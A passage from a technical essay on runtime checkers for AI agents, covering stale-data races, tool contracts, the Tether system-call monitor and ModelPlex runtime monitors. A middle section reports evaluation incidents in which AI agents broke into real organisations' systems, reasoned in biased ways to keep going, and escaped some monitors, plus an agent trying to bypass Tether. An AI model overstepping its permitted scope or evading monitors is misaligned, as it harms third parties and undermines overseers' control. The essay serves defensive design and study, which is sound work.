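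In the pedestrian tests, the simulated car never broke the safety rule, but it occasionally reached a state in which the shield permitted no action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to the model's coarse division of positions and speeds. The proof doesn't cover such states, or cases where a reading takes longer than the assumed maximum.

This method works for water because the level can change only by a limited amount in a second. A reservation can go from "unflown" to "flown" in one step, so an old status is weak evidence of the current one. A timetable would help, since a flight due at 18:00 is unlikely to have left by 16:00, but the checker would then need a model of departures.

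### A flight departs between the check and the cancellation

Suppose a customer is already on board when he asks the airline's agent to cancel reservation A1. The agent checks the flown status, and the customer keeps it busy with questions about his refund until after take-off:

| Time | In the real world | In the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | The plane is at the gate | Check A1: unflown |
| 14:00 | The plane takes off | No entry |
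| 14:03 | The passenger is in the air | Cancel A1 (proposed) |

The trace satisfies the flown-status formula because of the entry from 13:58, so the checker permits a cancellation that breaks the airline's policy.

Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) race. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in language-model agents, using tasks from AgentDojo. They excluded single-call tasks and those built around injected instructions, leaving 66. In 56 of these, one call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged, such as an inbox or a calendar. They labeled these 56 tasks because a harmful change could occur between the two calls, not because one had.

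Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures. In the first, a language model reworded the user's request so that the agent would check and act in a single step where possible. This only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, perhaps because the requests already left little choice of tools.

For the second, GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and labelled pairs of calls that could form a race. A monitor then looked for these pairs in the agent's plans. It detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences supplied with the tasks, but only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned itself. Lilienthal and Hong attribute this to missing context, because the same two calls may be harmless in one task and risky in another.

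The third countermeasure merged risky pairs of calls into a single tool, so that the language model no longer ran between the check and the action. With all three countermeasures, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to about five on 66 tasks. The average time between the two calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

A shorter gap makes an accidental clash less likely, but an attacker who can time a change precisely may still make it during the gap. Merging the calls eliminates the gap only if the underlying system also prevents changes while the merged tool runs. The measured gaps are much shorter than the one in the airline example, where the agent waits for a person to answer.

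Permissions can become outdated, just as data can. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found a recurring fault: systems check an authorisation once and then rely on it indefinitely. For example, an agent may keep a permission it received for a subtask after finishing that subtask. Only two of the papers dealt mainly with time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) races, in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. One of them found these races in ten open-source browser agents, where a page may change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks.

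### Closing the gap

Engineers can deal with outdated facts in several ways, which leave different guarantees:

| Remedy | Guarantee that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read again just before acting | The record met the condition at the second reading | An extra call, and a short gap remains |
| Check within the write itself | The record meets the condition when the write takes effect | Someone must include every relevant condition |
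| Treat several calls as one transaction | Outdated reads stop the transaction if the system tracks the change | Every tool needs a correct description and, where possible, a way to undo its effects |
| Set a freshness limit | The sensor reported the fact at most, say, 30 seconds ago | The agent must wait when readings are late |
| Treat unknown facts as violations | No action relies on a missing fact | Missing data block legitimate actions |

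Reading again at 14:03 would have shown that the flight had already been flown, but a second reading only shortens the gap between reading and writing. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested rereading on a PostgreSQL database with 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting a role. When they placed a change exactly between the second reading and the write, 45.5% of the decisions led to unsafe writes, the same share as without any check. This is the worst case, and most changes in an ordinary database would fall outside such a short gap.

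A database can close the gap by evaluating the condition in the same command that makes the change:

```
UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 'A1' AND flown = false
```

If the database already shows that the flight has departed, this command changes nothing. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, commands of this kind led to no unsafe writes in 3,520 decisions, as long as they included all the relevant conditions.

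An alternative is to give each record a version number and refuse the write if the number has changed since the agent read it. This was just as safe as checking explicit conditions, but it also blocked the agent after harmless changes. For the airline, a new meal preference would stop a valid cancellation. The version check blocked the action after 80% of 1,600 harmless changes, and the explicit condition blocked it after none. With version numbers, 38.1% of all decisions ended in a safe, completed action, compared with 74.4% with explicit conditions.

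Version numbers also work poorly if the language model has to repeat them. The small model Phi-4-mini miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the changed record, and 14.7% of the decisions on its proposals led to unsafe writes. When the surrounding program stored the number instead, there were no unsafe writes. Asking the models how confident they were didn't help, because their confidence was barely related to whether the action was safe.

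An explicit condition protects only against the hazards it covers. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the declared conditions, and the check caught none of them. A condition also covers only the data that the database can lock. If the airline's operations system reports departures to the reservation database ten minutes late, the command above can cancel a reservation while the passenger is in the air.

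#### Transactions across several tools

A trip may involve a flight, a hotel and a rental car from different companies, so no single database command can cover all three bookings. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups an agent's calls to such services into a transaction. The system records what the agent read and changed, and waits until all earlier transactions on the same resources have finished. If one of them changed something the agent read, Atomix aborts the agent's transaction.

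Atomix makes reversible bookings immediately, which gives the agent real confirmation numbers, and cancels the bookings if the transaction fails. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending a confirmation e-mail, until the end and tells the agent that they are queued. This partly solves the problem that an agent often needs the result of one call to choose the next. In one test, Atomix held back all 500 invalid e-mails and released all 500 valid ones.

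The guarantee holds only if every call with an effect goes through Atomix, each tool's effects are described correctly, and the program that coordinates the agents reports earlier work as finished only when it is. A description that covers more than the tool touches only slows the agents down, but one that leaves something out can let an outdated read through. Other people can also see the reversible bookings before the transaction is complete, and cancelling one may cost a fee.

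Atomix detects outdated reads by tracking its own transactions. A plane's departure isn't one of them, so it apparently wouldn't trigger an abort by itself. Atomix accepts custom checks before it completes a transaction, so an engineer could add a final check that the plane hasn't departed. The plane could still take off in the short gap between that check and the cancellation, unless the airline's own system can test the status as it cancels.

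#### Freshness limits and missing facts

Sometimes the checker can't read the current state and has to rely on the latest sensor report. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) developed Edge SkillGuard, a checker for smart-home agents. One of its rules lets an agent unlock the front door only if a phone, a camera or a button reported the resident's presence less than 30 seconds ago. The checker also refuses the request if the report is missing, has the wrong data type or has a timestamp in the future.

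In tests on a home network without real locks, the checker refused all 682 requests that violated one of five policies and permitted all 150 valid ones. The median delay was about a millisecond. When Zhan and colleagues removed the two rules about presence, the checker permitted all 24 requests with missing or outdated presence data.

The freshness limit reduces the risk at the door but doesn't guarantee that the resident is still there, because someone can leave the house within 30 seconds. A limit's effect depends on how fast the fact can change. For the tank, a one-second limit caps the delay, so a shield that allows for this delay can guarantee safety. Zhan and colleagues point out that a stolen phone near the door or a replayed camera recording can also produce a fresh but false report.

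The simplest form of Carr and colleagues' method is to refuse an action when a fact is missing. If a reservation's flown status is unknown, cancelling it is safe in only one of the two possible states. A closed-world fact base treats missing facts as false, so it is this cautious about steps that a rule requires but not about steps that a rule forbids.

Refusal is more disruptive the more often data are missing. All the valid requests in the smart-home tests had complete data, so the perfect acceptance rate doesn't show how often a flat sensor battery would lock a resident out. Refusing also works only where waiting is safe, so it doesn't work for the tank when its level sensor fails.

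### Facts that a learned model misreads

Some of the yes-or-no facts that a rule needs don't appear in any record, so a learned model has to infer them. It may have to judge whether a customer who said "I suppose that's fine" agreed to a cancellation, or whether a camera image shows a clear road. If the model misses a pedestrian, tracking every possible state doesn't help, because the shield removes the true state from the set it tracks.

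Language models can misread even exact data. Zhan and colleagues gave six configurations of open models the full door policy in words and a tool for reading the sensor data. The models still unlocked the door for 25% of the unauthorised requests. In 177 of these 183 cases, they had looked up the data that showed they should refuse. They were especially likely to accept nearly correct values, such as "Phone" instead of "phone" (accepted 69% of the time) or a report one or two seconds too old (33%). A separate language model used only as a checker permitted 18% of unauthorised requests, while a program that made exact comparisons of the values permitted none.

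It therefore makes sense to use a learned model only for facts that ordinary code can't establish. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a checker called JevAct that works this way. Beforehand, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the airline's policy into code that checks tool records and yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed the cancellation. A separate model, Kev-27B, reads the conversation and gives a probability for each answer, whereas in the system by Kamath and colleagues, the agent itself recorded the customer's consent.

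JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If Kev gives a 40% probability that the customer confirmed, JevAct treats the cancellation as confirmed. This reduces false alarms, but it is the opposite of treating unknown facts as violations. A more cautious airline could require a probability of at least 95%, but the agent would then have to ask more customers to confirm again.

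When JevAct rejects a call, the agent gets an explanation and can try again. After two revisions, JevAct carries out the next proposal without checking it. This prevents endless loops but means JevAct can't guarantee compliance, even if all of Kev's answers are correct.

With JevAct, four of six agents solved more of the airline tasks in all three attempts, and two solved fewer. GPT-4.1 rose from 36% to 46%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 68% to 66%, a difference of one task out of 50. On telephone-support tasks, all eight agents improved, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. But the improvement on these tasks disappeared when a different language model played the customer.

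A smaller test, with a single attempt at each airline task, separated the parts of JevAct:

| Check on GPT-4.1's actions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without a reason to suspect it | 50.0% |
| Kev's answers only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's answers | 72.0% |

So most of the improvement came from exact checks of the records. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending back random changes helped as much as the full system, so that agent may just have benefited from a second try. All these figures count solved tasks, not violations, and give little indication of how often Kev misread a conversation.

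If an airline measured Kev's error rate on its own conversations, the method by Solko-Breslin and colleagues could turn it into an upper limit on the risk of a wrong cancellation, valid as long as customers kept writing in the same way. Kev's own probabilities can't replace this measurement, because answers given a probability of 95% are not guaranteed to be right 95% of the time. For consent, it is safer to avoid interpretation altogether, for example with a "confirm cancellation" button that records the click directly in the database. This adds a step for the customer but gives the checker an exact record.

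Even a checker that read the conversation perfectly would miss many mistakes. Of 260 calls with known answers, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those broke none of the rules in the compiled questions. The questions covered the airline's policy but not everything the customer had asked for, so an agent could follow every rule and still cancel the wrong trip.

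## Effects that the model does not describe

Even a checker with complete, up-to-date facts can permit harm if an action does more than its description covers. Suppose the airline's booking system links a child's reservation, A2, to the parent's reservation, A1, and cancels both when someone cancels one. The agent confirms that nobody has flown any part of A1 and proposes to cancel it. The checker permits the call because it evaluates only the cancellation of A1, but the system also cancels A2, although the child has already flown the first leg.

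### Tool contracts as assumptions

A checker's information about a tool comes from the tool's contract. *ToolGate* (2026) expresses each contract as a *Hoare triple*, a notation from program verification:

$$\{P\}\ \text{tool}\ \{Q\}$$

Under a contract for a tool call, if the precondition $P$ holds before the call, the postcondition $Q$ holds after it. For a tool that lists files, $P$ requires that the current directory exists, and $Q$ requires that the result is the list of files in it. If a new version of the tool also sends every listing to a remote server, the contract still holds, because $Q$ concerns only the result, and a checker that relies on the contract still permits the call. A useful contract therefore has to cover what a call leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

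Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, separate the routine that a tool runs from the model of its effects. Their agent has to supply a machine-checkable proof with every call. Let $D(s,a)$ be the states that the contract allows during or after call $a$ in state $s$, and let $C$ be the states that satisfy the constraints. The proof has to show that

$$D(s,a)\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad D(s,a)\subseteq C$$

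Without the first condition, the checker would permit any call for which the contract declares no outcome, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Let $E(s,a)$ be the states that can really occur. The proof also holds for the real call if $E(s,a)\subseteq D(s,a)$, which is the transition premise for shields applied to a single tool. The proof checker can't test this inclusion because it has only the contract.

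One of their examples is a travel agent with a budget of 2,000 euros. To add some invented figures, suppose it has spent 1,100 euros and wants to book a hotel for 900. If the contract declares that a booking adds its price to the total, the new total is exactly 2,000 and the proof succeeds. The booking service then adds a 5% fee, which the contract leaves out, so the actual total is 2,045 euros even though every step of the proof was correct.

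Ciliberto and colleagues split what is missing here into two conditions. *Fidelity* requires the recorded state to remain a valid description of the world. *Adequacy* requires every world that a compliant record describes to be safe. Write $\rho(w,s)$ if the record $s$ correctly describes the world $w$. Adequacy is then

$$\rho(w,s)\wedge C(s)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathit{Safe}(w)$$

The hotel fee violates either fidelity or adequacy, depending on what the recorded total is meant to include. If it is meant to include everything the family has paid, the total is now wrong and fidelity fails. If it is meant to include only room prices, the total is correct, but keeping room prices under 2,000 euros doesn't keep the family within its budget, so adequacy fails. In the version by Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent books with an amount that caps all charges, including fees. If the booking service respects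 the cap, real spending is at most the recorded total, which is at most 2,000 euros.

They prove that if both conditions hold, along with assumptions about the checker and the tool models, the world stays safe for every sequence of requests, even from a malicious agent. The proof doesn't show that any particular booking service meets the conditions, so someone has to examine the service and take responsibility for that claim.

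Writing contracts by hand is slow, so *Contract2Tool* (2026) has a model predict each tool's preconditions, effects and risk level from the available evidence. A validation step then maps the predicted terms to a fixed vocabulary. This step catches malformed or duplicate entries, but it does not catch a contract that leaves out the linked reservation, because that contract is still well formed.

### Tether: observing the effects first

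It may be impossible to write a contract for an agent that works in a computer's terminal. A one-line command can start a script that reads files, changes others and contacts a server, without any of this appearing in the command's text. If the checker ran the command to find out, the effects would occur before it could block them.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) solves this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. As the command runs, Tether records its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write data or use the network. A local proxy holds every outgoing network request. Tether translates the recording into a sequence of abstract actions and checks them against a policy. If the policy permits all of them, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the copy.

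*Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor can stage file changes in a copy, but has to decide whether to allow a network request before sending it if the agent needs the actual reply. Tether also decides before sending, by checking the actions so far whenever the proxy holds a request. It can't recall a forwarded request if a later part of the same command breaks the policy.

#### How labels follow the data

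Every file and network address has a sensitivity label: public, internal, sensitive or secret. The agent has a label too, for the most sensitive data in its context. Eleven abstract actions change these labels:

| Abstract actions | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read a file; receive data from the network | The agent's label rises to the source's label, if that is higher |
| Write | The file's label rises to the agent's label, if that is higher |
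| Create | The new file's content gets the agent's label |
| Delete | The file's label returns to the lowest level |
| Copy; concatenate; download to a file | The destination gets the highest label among its sources, and the agent's label stays the same |
| Send data from the agent's context; upload a file | None, but the policy can check the labels first |
| Gain higher privileges | None, but the agent's privilege level changes |

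Let $c$ be the agent's label and $\sigma(f)$ the label of the content of file $f$. Reading $f$ changes $c$ to $\max(c,\sigma(f))$. Copying $f$ to $g$ changes $\sigma(g)$ to $\sigma(f)$ or the label of the folder that contains $g$, whichever is higher. A second set of labels records whether data come from a trusted source.

In the main example by Sistla and colleagues, an agent may read a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, but mustn't send it to an outside site. It may upload public status reports to that site. The agent proposes three commands:

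| Command | Label of `report.txt` beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload `report.txt` | Public | Permitted |
| 2. Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Public | Permitted, and the label becomes "sensitive" |
| 3. Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Refused |

The first and third commands are identical, so a checker that evaluated each command separately would treat them alike. Tether can tell them apart because the second command changed the file's label. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file first, the label passes through both copies and Tether still blocks the upload. The agent can upload a separate report copied from a public template, because that report remains public.

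A checker that keeps a history of events but no labels has to search the history for the chain of copies. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services that needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copying actions. With $m$ kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to $k$ copies takes $\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$ patterns, or $3+9+27=39$ when $m=k=3$. A broader rule that blocked the upload of anything written after the agent read the inventory would cover every chain, but would also block the harmless report.

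#### Why Tether overstates data flow

System calls show that a program read one file and then wrote another, but not whether any data from the first file went into the second. No method can determine this exactly for arbitrary programs. Tether therefore assumes that the data did flow, which makes its account a conservative abstraction.

The drawback is clearest when an agent searches the whole disk for a word. The search program opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks further actions, even though the agent may have received only a few harmless lines.

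To keep this manageable, Tether ignores the unmodified standard system files that almost every program reads at startup, and groups other unmodified system folders into a single resource.

#### What Lean proves and what it takes for granted

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language whose small kernel also checks mathematical proofs. They proved, among other general properties, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, that adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged.

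They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their tests. One is that secret data never leave the local machine and its network, while sensitive data may also reach the application's own services. Another is that an agent never gets higher privileges after reading sensitive, secret or untrusted data. The proofs cover every starting state and permitted sequences of actions of any length, including combinations that no test has tried. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean's kernel checks each step, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false theorem.

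All these theorems concern sequences of abstract actions. They apply to a real command only if Tether translates the command's system calls correctly, an assumption that Sistla and colleagues call the *semantic contract*. If the translation misses a copy, the destination keeps a label that is too low, and the policy, applied correctly to that label, permits an upload that should be refused. A terminal agent thus needs a contract for the operating system instead of one for every command, which is easier to maintain because the operating system has a limited number of calls, while commands vary endlessly.

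The evidence for this contract comes from tests. Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and checked Tether's decisions against those labels. They also had an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash try to bypass the monitor in ten tasks. Early versions missed some data flows, including those through hard links (second names for the same file), and the agent succeeded 40% of the time. After two rounds of fixes, it no longer succeeded. This shows that the known gaps are closed, but ten tasks are few for an interface as large as an operating system's.

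#### Results and scope

The main tests replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which agents do software or administration work, some of them with a hidden harmful side task. For comparison, Sistla and colleagues ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) judges each action, both with its default rules and with Tether's policy as text:

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
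|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

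On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy blocked far fewer harmless runs than Tether and missed only two attacks. But it couldn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts, and its verdict on the same run could change between attempts.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, 17 from reads of sensitive or secret files, and 7 from contact with undeclared hosts. The overall false-alarm rate of 4.7% may still be a nuisance where attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each run that contains one.

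The 100% figure covers only runs *in scope*, meaning that every action ran in the foreground, left a trace that Tether could capture, and belonged to a type that it models. It therefore measures how well the policy works when the translation has complete information. The figure may also be somewhat high because Sistla and colleagues refined the shared rules by trying them on benchmark runs. However, they didn't use information about the side tasks to set each task's labels and exceptions.

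Sistla and colleagues declared two kinds of run out of scope. The first covers attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as harmful changes to code that the agent is allowed to edit. They put 28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of the LinuxArena runs in this group, and argue that recognising these attacks requires judging content. The second covers runs with background processes or databases, whose internal data flows Tether doesn't follow. This group accounts for another 36.3% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of the LinuxArena runs. A stricter policy can detect such actions and block them or ask the user, but most LinuxArena agents would then need permission to do their normal work.

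### Every effect has to pass through the checker

Tether's guarantee also requires that the agent can't act on the real machine by another route. Security engineers call this requirement *complete mediation*. It is one of the classical properties of a *reference monitor*, a program that controls all access to protected resources. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) lists the other properties as resistance to tampering and a verifiable design.

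Ciliberto and colleagues explain why tools' contracts depend on isolating the agent. If an agent can delete messages directly while an approved tool is reading the mailbox, what the tool finds depends on the agent as well as the tool. A contract could cover everything that any agent might do in the meantime, but that would include violations, so the checker would have to refuse every call. It is easier to isolate the agent, for example in a sandbox with no network connection, and to keep the passwords in the tools. The contracts then hold whichever agent uses the tools.

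Many current checkers are libraries that run inside the agent's own program. Son (2026) points out in *Governed MCP* that an agent that can execute code there has the same privileges as the checker and can switch it off or change its verdict. Son moved the checks into the core of an experimental operating system and listed the routes from an agent to the system. An earlier version of the paper claimed that all 123 routes were checked. After rebuilding the test, Son counted 59 routes, including six that reach real resources without a check, and withdrew the claim. Even the designer of a small system can therefore misjudge whether its checks cover every route.

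*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) states that its guarantee covers only actions that pass through its own wrappers and hooks. *Sovereign Execution Broker* tries to block other routes by having the cloud infrastructure reject every change that arrives without the broker's credentials, which the agent does not have.

### Isolation that existed only in the prompt

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance for a constraint. A *prompt-only* constraint is an instruction to the language model, and nothing checks whether the model follows it. With a *code-checked* constraint, a program tests for violations and rejects them. With a *capability-bound* constraint, the agent has no means of violating it.

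In 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had confused the first level with the third. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises. In six runs, the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

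The company had searched 141,006 runs, but the search missed some runs that also had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic added an incident from January 2026, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four.

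This is an unusually clear case of a false environment model. Everyone involved assumed that any machine an agent could reach was part of the exercise. Under that assumption, attacking a reachable machine was harmless, and no constraint forbade it. The prompts didn't list which machines were in scope. A list would have helped only as far as the agents obeyed it, while disconnecting the machines would have worked regardless of what the agents believed.

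It was hard to establish what the agents believed. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the agents had written that the real systems were part of a simulation. The later assessment withdrew this reading and found that the agents had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was a permitted target.

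Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block actions while an agent works caught such behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying case, involving Claude Mythos 5, because that reasoning led them to treat nothing as real. A monitor that takes its environment model from the agent can repeat the agent's mistakes.

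Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Those models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas the Claude models used an open connection. Checking that the network was disconnected would have revealed the open connection but probably not the flaw.

### Why optimisation finds the gaps

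A learned agent may encounter gaps in an environment model more often than chance would suggest, because training directs it towards whatever earns reward. In the tank example, with a new pump that delivers 2.5 litres a second, the tank can overflow only if the valve opens between 92.5 and 93 litres. A controller that opened the valve at random levels between 4 and 93 litres would open it in that range about 0.6% of the time. But if the heater uses least energy when the tank is nearly full, a well-trained agent opens the valve at 93 litres whenever it can, and nearly every opening risks an overflow.

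The effect depends on whether the gap and the reward go together. Suppose 1% of the plans that a checker permits have a harmful effect missing from the contracts. An agent that picks a permitted plan at random causes harm 1% of the time. Another agent draws 100 plans at random and carries out the one with the highest reward:

| Reward of the harmful plans | Chance that the agent picks one |
|---|---|
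| Higher than all the others | $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63% |
| Unrelated to the harm | 1% |
| Lower than all the others | Practically zero |

Optimisation makes some gaps more dangerous and others less so. The more dangerous kind seems common, because constraints exist largely to rule out shortcuts that increase the agent's reward, and any shortcut they miss still increases it. Ciliberto and colleagues make the same point about contracts in general, that an agent optimising within the clauses pushes towards the places where the clauses differ from the intended protection.

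The incidents at Anthropic fit this pattern. In two of the first three, the agents turned to real systems after failing to reach the practice target. In the fourth, the agent accidentally made its own target unreachable, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It tried eight times to end the task and then looked for other ways to complete it. Because the exercise no longer had a solution, any plan that seemed likely to succeed had to go outside it. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so the agents had plenty of time to search.

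Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The attempts to get round Tether also show that an agent searching for gaps can find some its designers overlooked.

None of this measures the effect of optimisation itself, because neither company compared its agents with random behaviour or with less thoroughly trained versions of the same agent. The agent in the Tether test had instructions to look for gaps, so the test shows what a search can find, not how often an agent with an ordinary task would find it. Seven runs are also a tiny share of those Anthropic searched. In the simulated exercise, the agents acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

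Some of Anthropic's findings show, however, that more training doesn't always make an agent more likely to exploit a gap. The company searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples occurred during reinforcement learning, but the rate didn't rise as training went on. It fell across successive production models, and additional alignment training reduced it. What the training rewards may matter more than the amount of training.

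METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 cases at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count doesn't show how often agents behave this way or whether training caused it. To find out, METR wants outside investigators to have access to the models and training data.

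A more direct test would put a known gap into a simulated environment and count how often an agent encounters it at successive stages of training. A random policy limited to the same permitted actions would provide the baseline. Repeating the test with gaps that raise, lower or don't affect the reward would show whether the effect depends on reward as predicted.

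## Testing the model against the world while the agent runs

A program can compare an environment model with what happens at each step, even though nobody can prove in advance that the model leaves nothing out. If a tank's level rises faster than the model allows, the model is wrong, even if the proof built on it is valid.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, models a bouncing ball that loses no speed when it hits the ground, and a theorem prover confirms that the modelled ball never rises above its starting height. A program that compares the speed before and after each bounce would find a mismatch with the model as soon as a real ball hit the ground. This mismatch is harmless, because a ball that loses speed stays lower. A mismatch means only that the proof no longer applies, and the system may still be safe.

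### Three monitors from one verified model

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such comparisons automatically from a model that someone has already proved safe. Their running example is also a water tank, but one that is easier to control. At each decision, the controller measures the level $x$ and chooses the net flow $f$ into the tank, which can be negative because the tank also has a drain valve. With $m$ for the maximum level and $\varepsilon$ for the longest time between decisions, the verified controller may choose any flow with

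$$-1\le f\le\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$$

If a 100-litre tank holds 99 litres and the controller decides at least every two seconds, it may add up to half a litre a second, because the level can then reach at most 100 litres before the next decision.

ModelPlex turns this model into three monitors:

- The *controller monitor* checks the real controller's choice before the valves move. If the flow lies outside the limits above, a verified default action replaces it.
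- The *model monitor* checks whether the model can explain the observed change. If the level was $x$ and is $x^+$ after $t$ seconds, the model requires $x^+=x+ft$, with $0\le t\le\varepsilon$ and neither level below zero. In practice, the monitor needs some slack, because no real flow is exactly $f$.
- The *prediction monitor* assumes that the real flow may differ from the chosen one by a limited amount, and permits a choice only if every level that could result is safe. With a tolerance of 0.1 litres a second, filling at 0.5 from 99 litres could end at 100.2, so this monitor permits at most 0.4.

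It might seem simpler to watch for a level above $m$, but by then the tank has overflowed.

The model monitor must check whether any run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. Searching for such a run while the tank fills would take too long, because the model contains loops and differential equations, so a theorem prover reduces the question to arithmetic beforehand. This also prevents mistakes that are easy to make when writing the check by hand, such as testing for a negative level after a step but not before it. The resulting formulas assume unlimited numerical precision, which no processor has. VeriPhy, a later tool that Platzer describes, translates them into machine code and proves the translation correct.

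### What a passed check proves

If the run starts in a safe state and every observed step satisfies the model monitor, then the verified model allows each step and the safety proof covers it. The monitor therefore tests the transition premise of the transfer proof on the steps that occur, whereas a shield relies on the premise holding for all steps.

A passed check covers only what has already happened. To cover the next step, Mitsch and Platzer have to assume that the real system departs from the model by no more than some limit, and that a measurement arrives at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. Without the limit, the monitors still detect departures whenever a measurement arrives, but the response is a best effort with no guarantee.

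The theorem also assumes that everything the model treats as constant, such as the tank's capacity, stays constant. With the 95-litre replacement tank, every change in the level would fit the model until water ran over the rim. The model monitor checks whether the world changes as the model predicts, but it can't check whether the states the model labels as safe are safe.

### A mismatch at 95.5 litres

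The hot-water tank with the three-second rule is harder to protect. With the new 2.5-litre pump and nobody drawing water, the level rises from 93 litres to 95.5 in the first second after the valve opens. The model monitor raises an alarm, because the model allows a rise of at most 2 litres.

The alarm comes about two seconds before the overflow, but closing the valve then breaks the three-second rule. The operator has to choose between a little wear on the valve and an overflow.

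The alarm could not have come earlier, because the evidence came from the first second of filling. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove two theorems that show how controller errors differ from departures by the environment. A monitor can replace a bad controller choice before it takes effect, which keeps the system safe. When the environment departs from the model, the fallback keeps the system safe provided it takes over at the start of the step in which the departure happens. But the monitor detects the departure at the end of that step, and, in their words, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else".

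The system therefore needs enough room to absorb whatever happens before the response takes effect. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the pump delivers $q$ litres a second and the inflow stops after $s$ seconds, the level stays below 100 as long as $93+qs<100$. How much inflow the tank can withstand depends on the fallback:

| Response to the mismatch | Inflow stops after | Safe for an inflow below |
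|---|---|---|
| Close the valve immediately | 1 second | 7 litres a second |
| Close it immediately, with readings one second late | 2 seconds | 3.5 litres a second |
| Wait until the three-second rule allows closing | 3 seconds | 2.33 litres a second |

Permission to break the three-second rule in an emergency thus triples the inflow that the tank can withstand.

An engineer who wants to keep the rule can instead add a margin at the start. A prediction monitor could treat the three seconds of filling as a single decision, allow for half a litre a second more than the model does, and let the valve open only below 92.5 litres. This works for the 2.5-litre pump but not for a 3-litre one, because the margin only covers errors up to the assumed limit.

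In the ModelPlex example the choice is easier, because the controller can always drain a tank that is too full.

### When the sensor is imprecise

A monitor with an imprecise sensor has to accept every pair of readings that a possible pair of levels could have produced. If the sensor may be off by half a litre either way, the reading can rise by 3 litres in a second while the valve is open, even if the level rises by only 2.

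A shield that takes the error into account might open the valve at a reading of 92.5, because the real level is then at most 93. If the sensor happens to be exactly right and the new pump delivers 2.5 litres a second, the readings develop like this:

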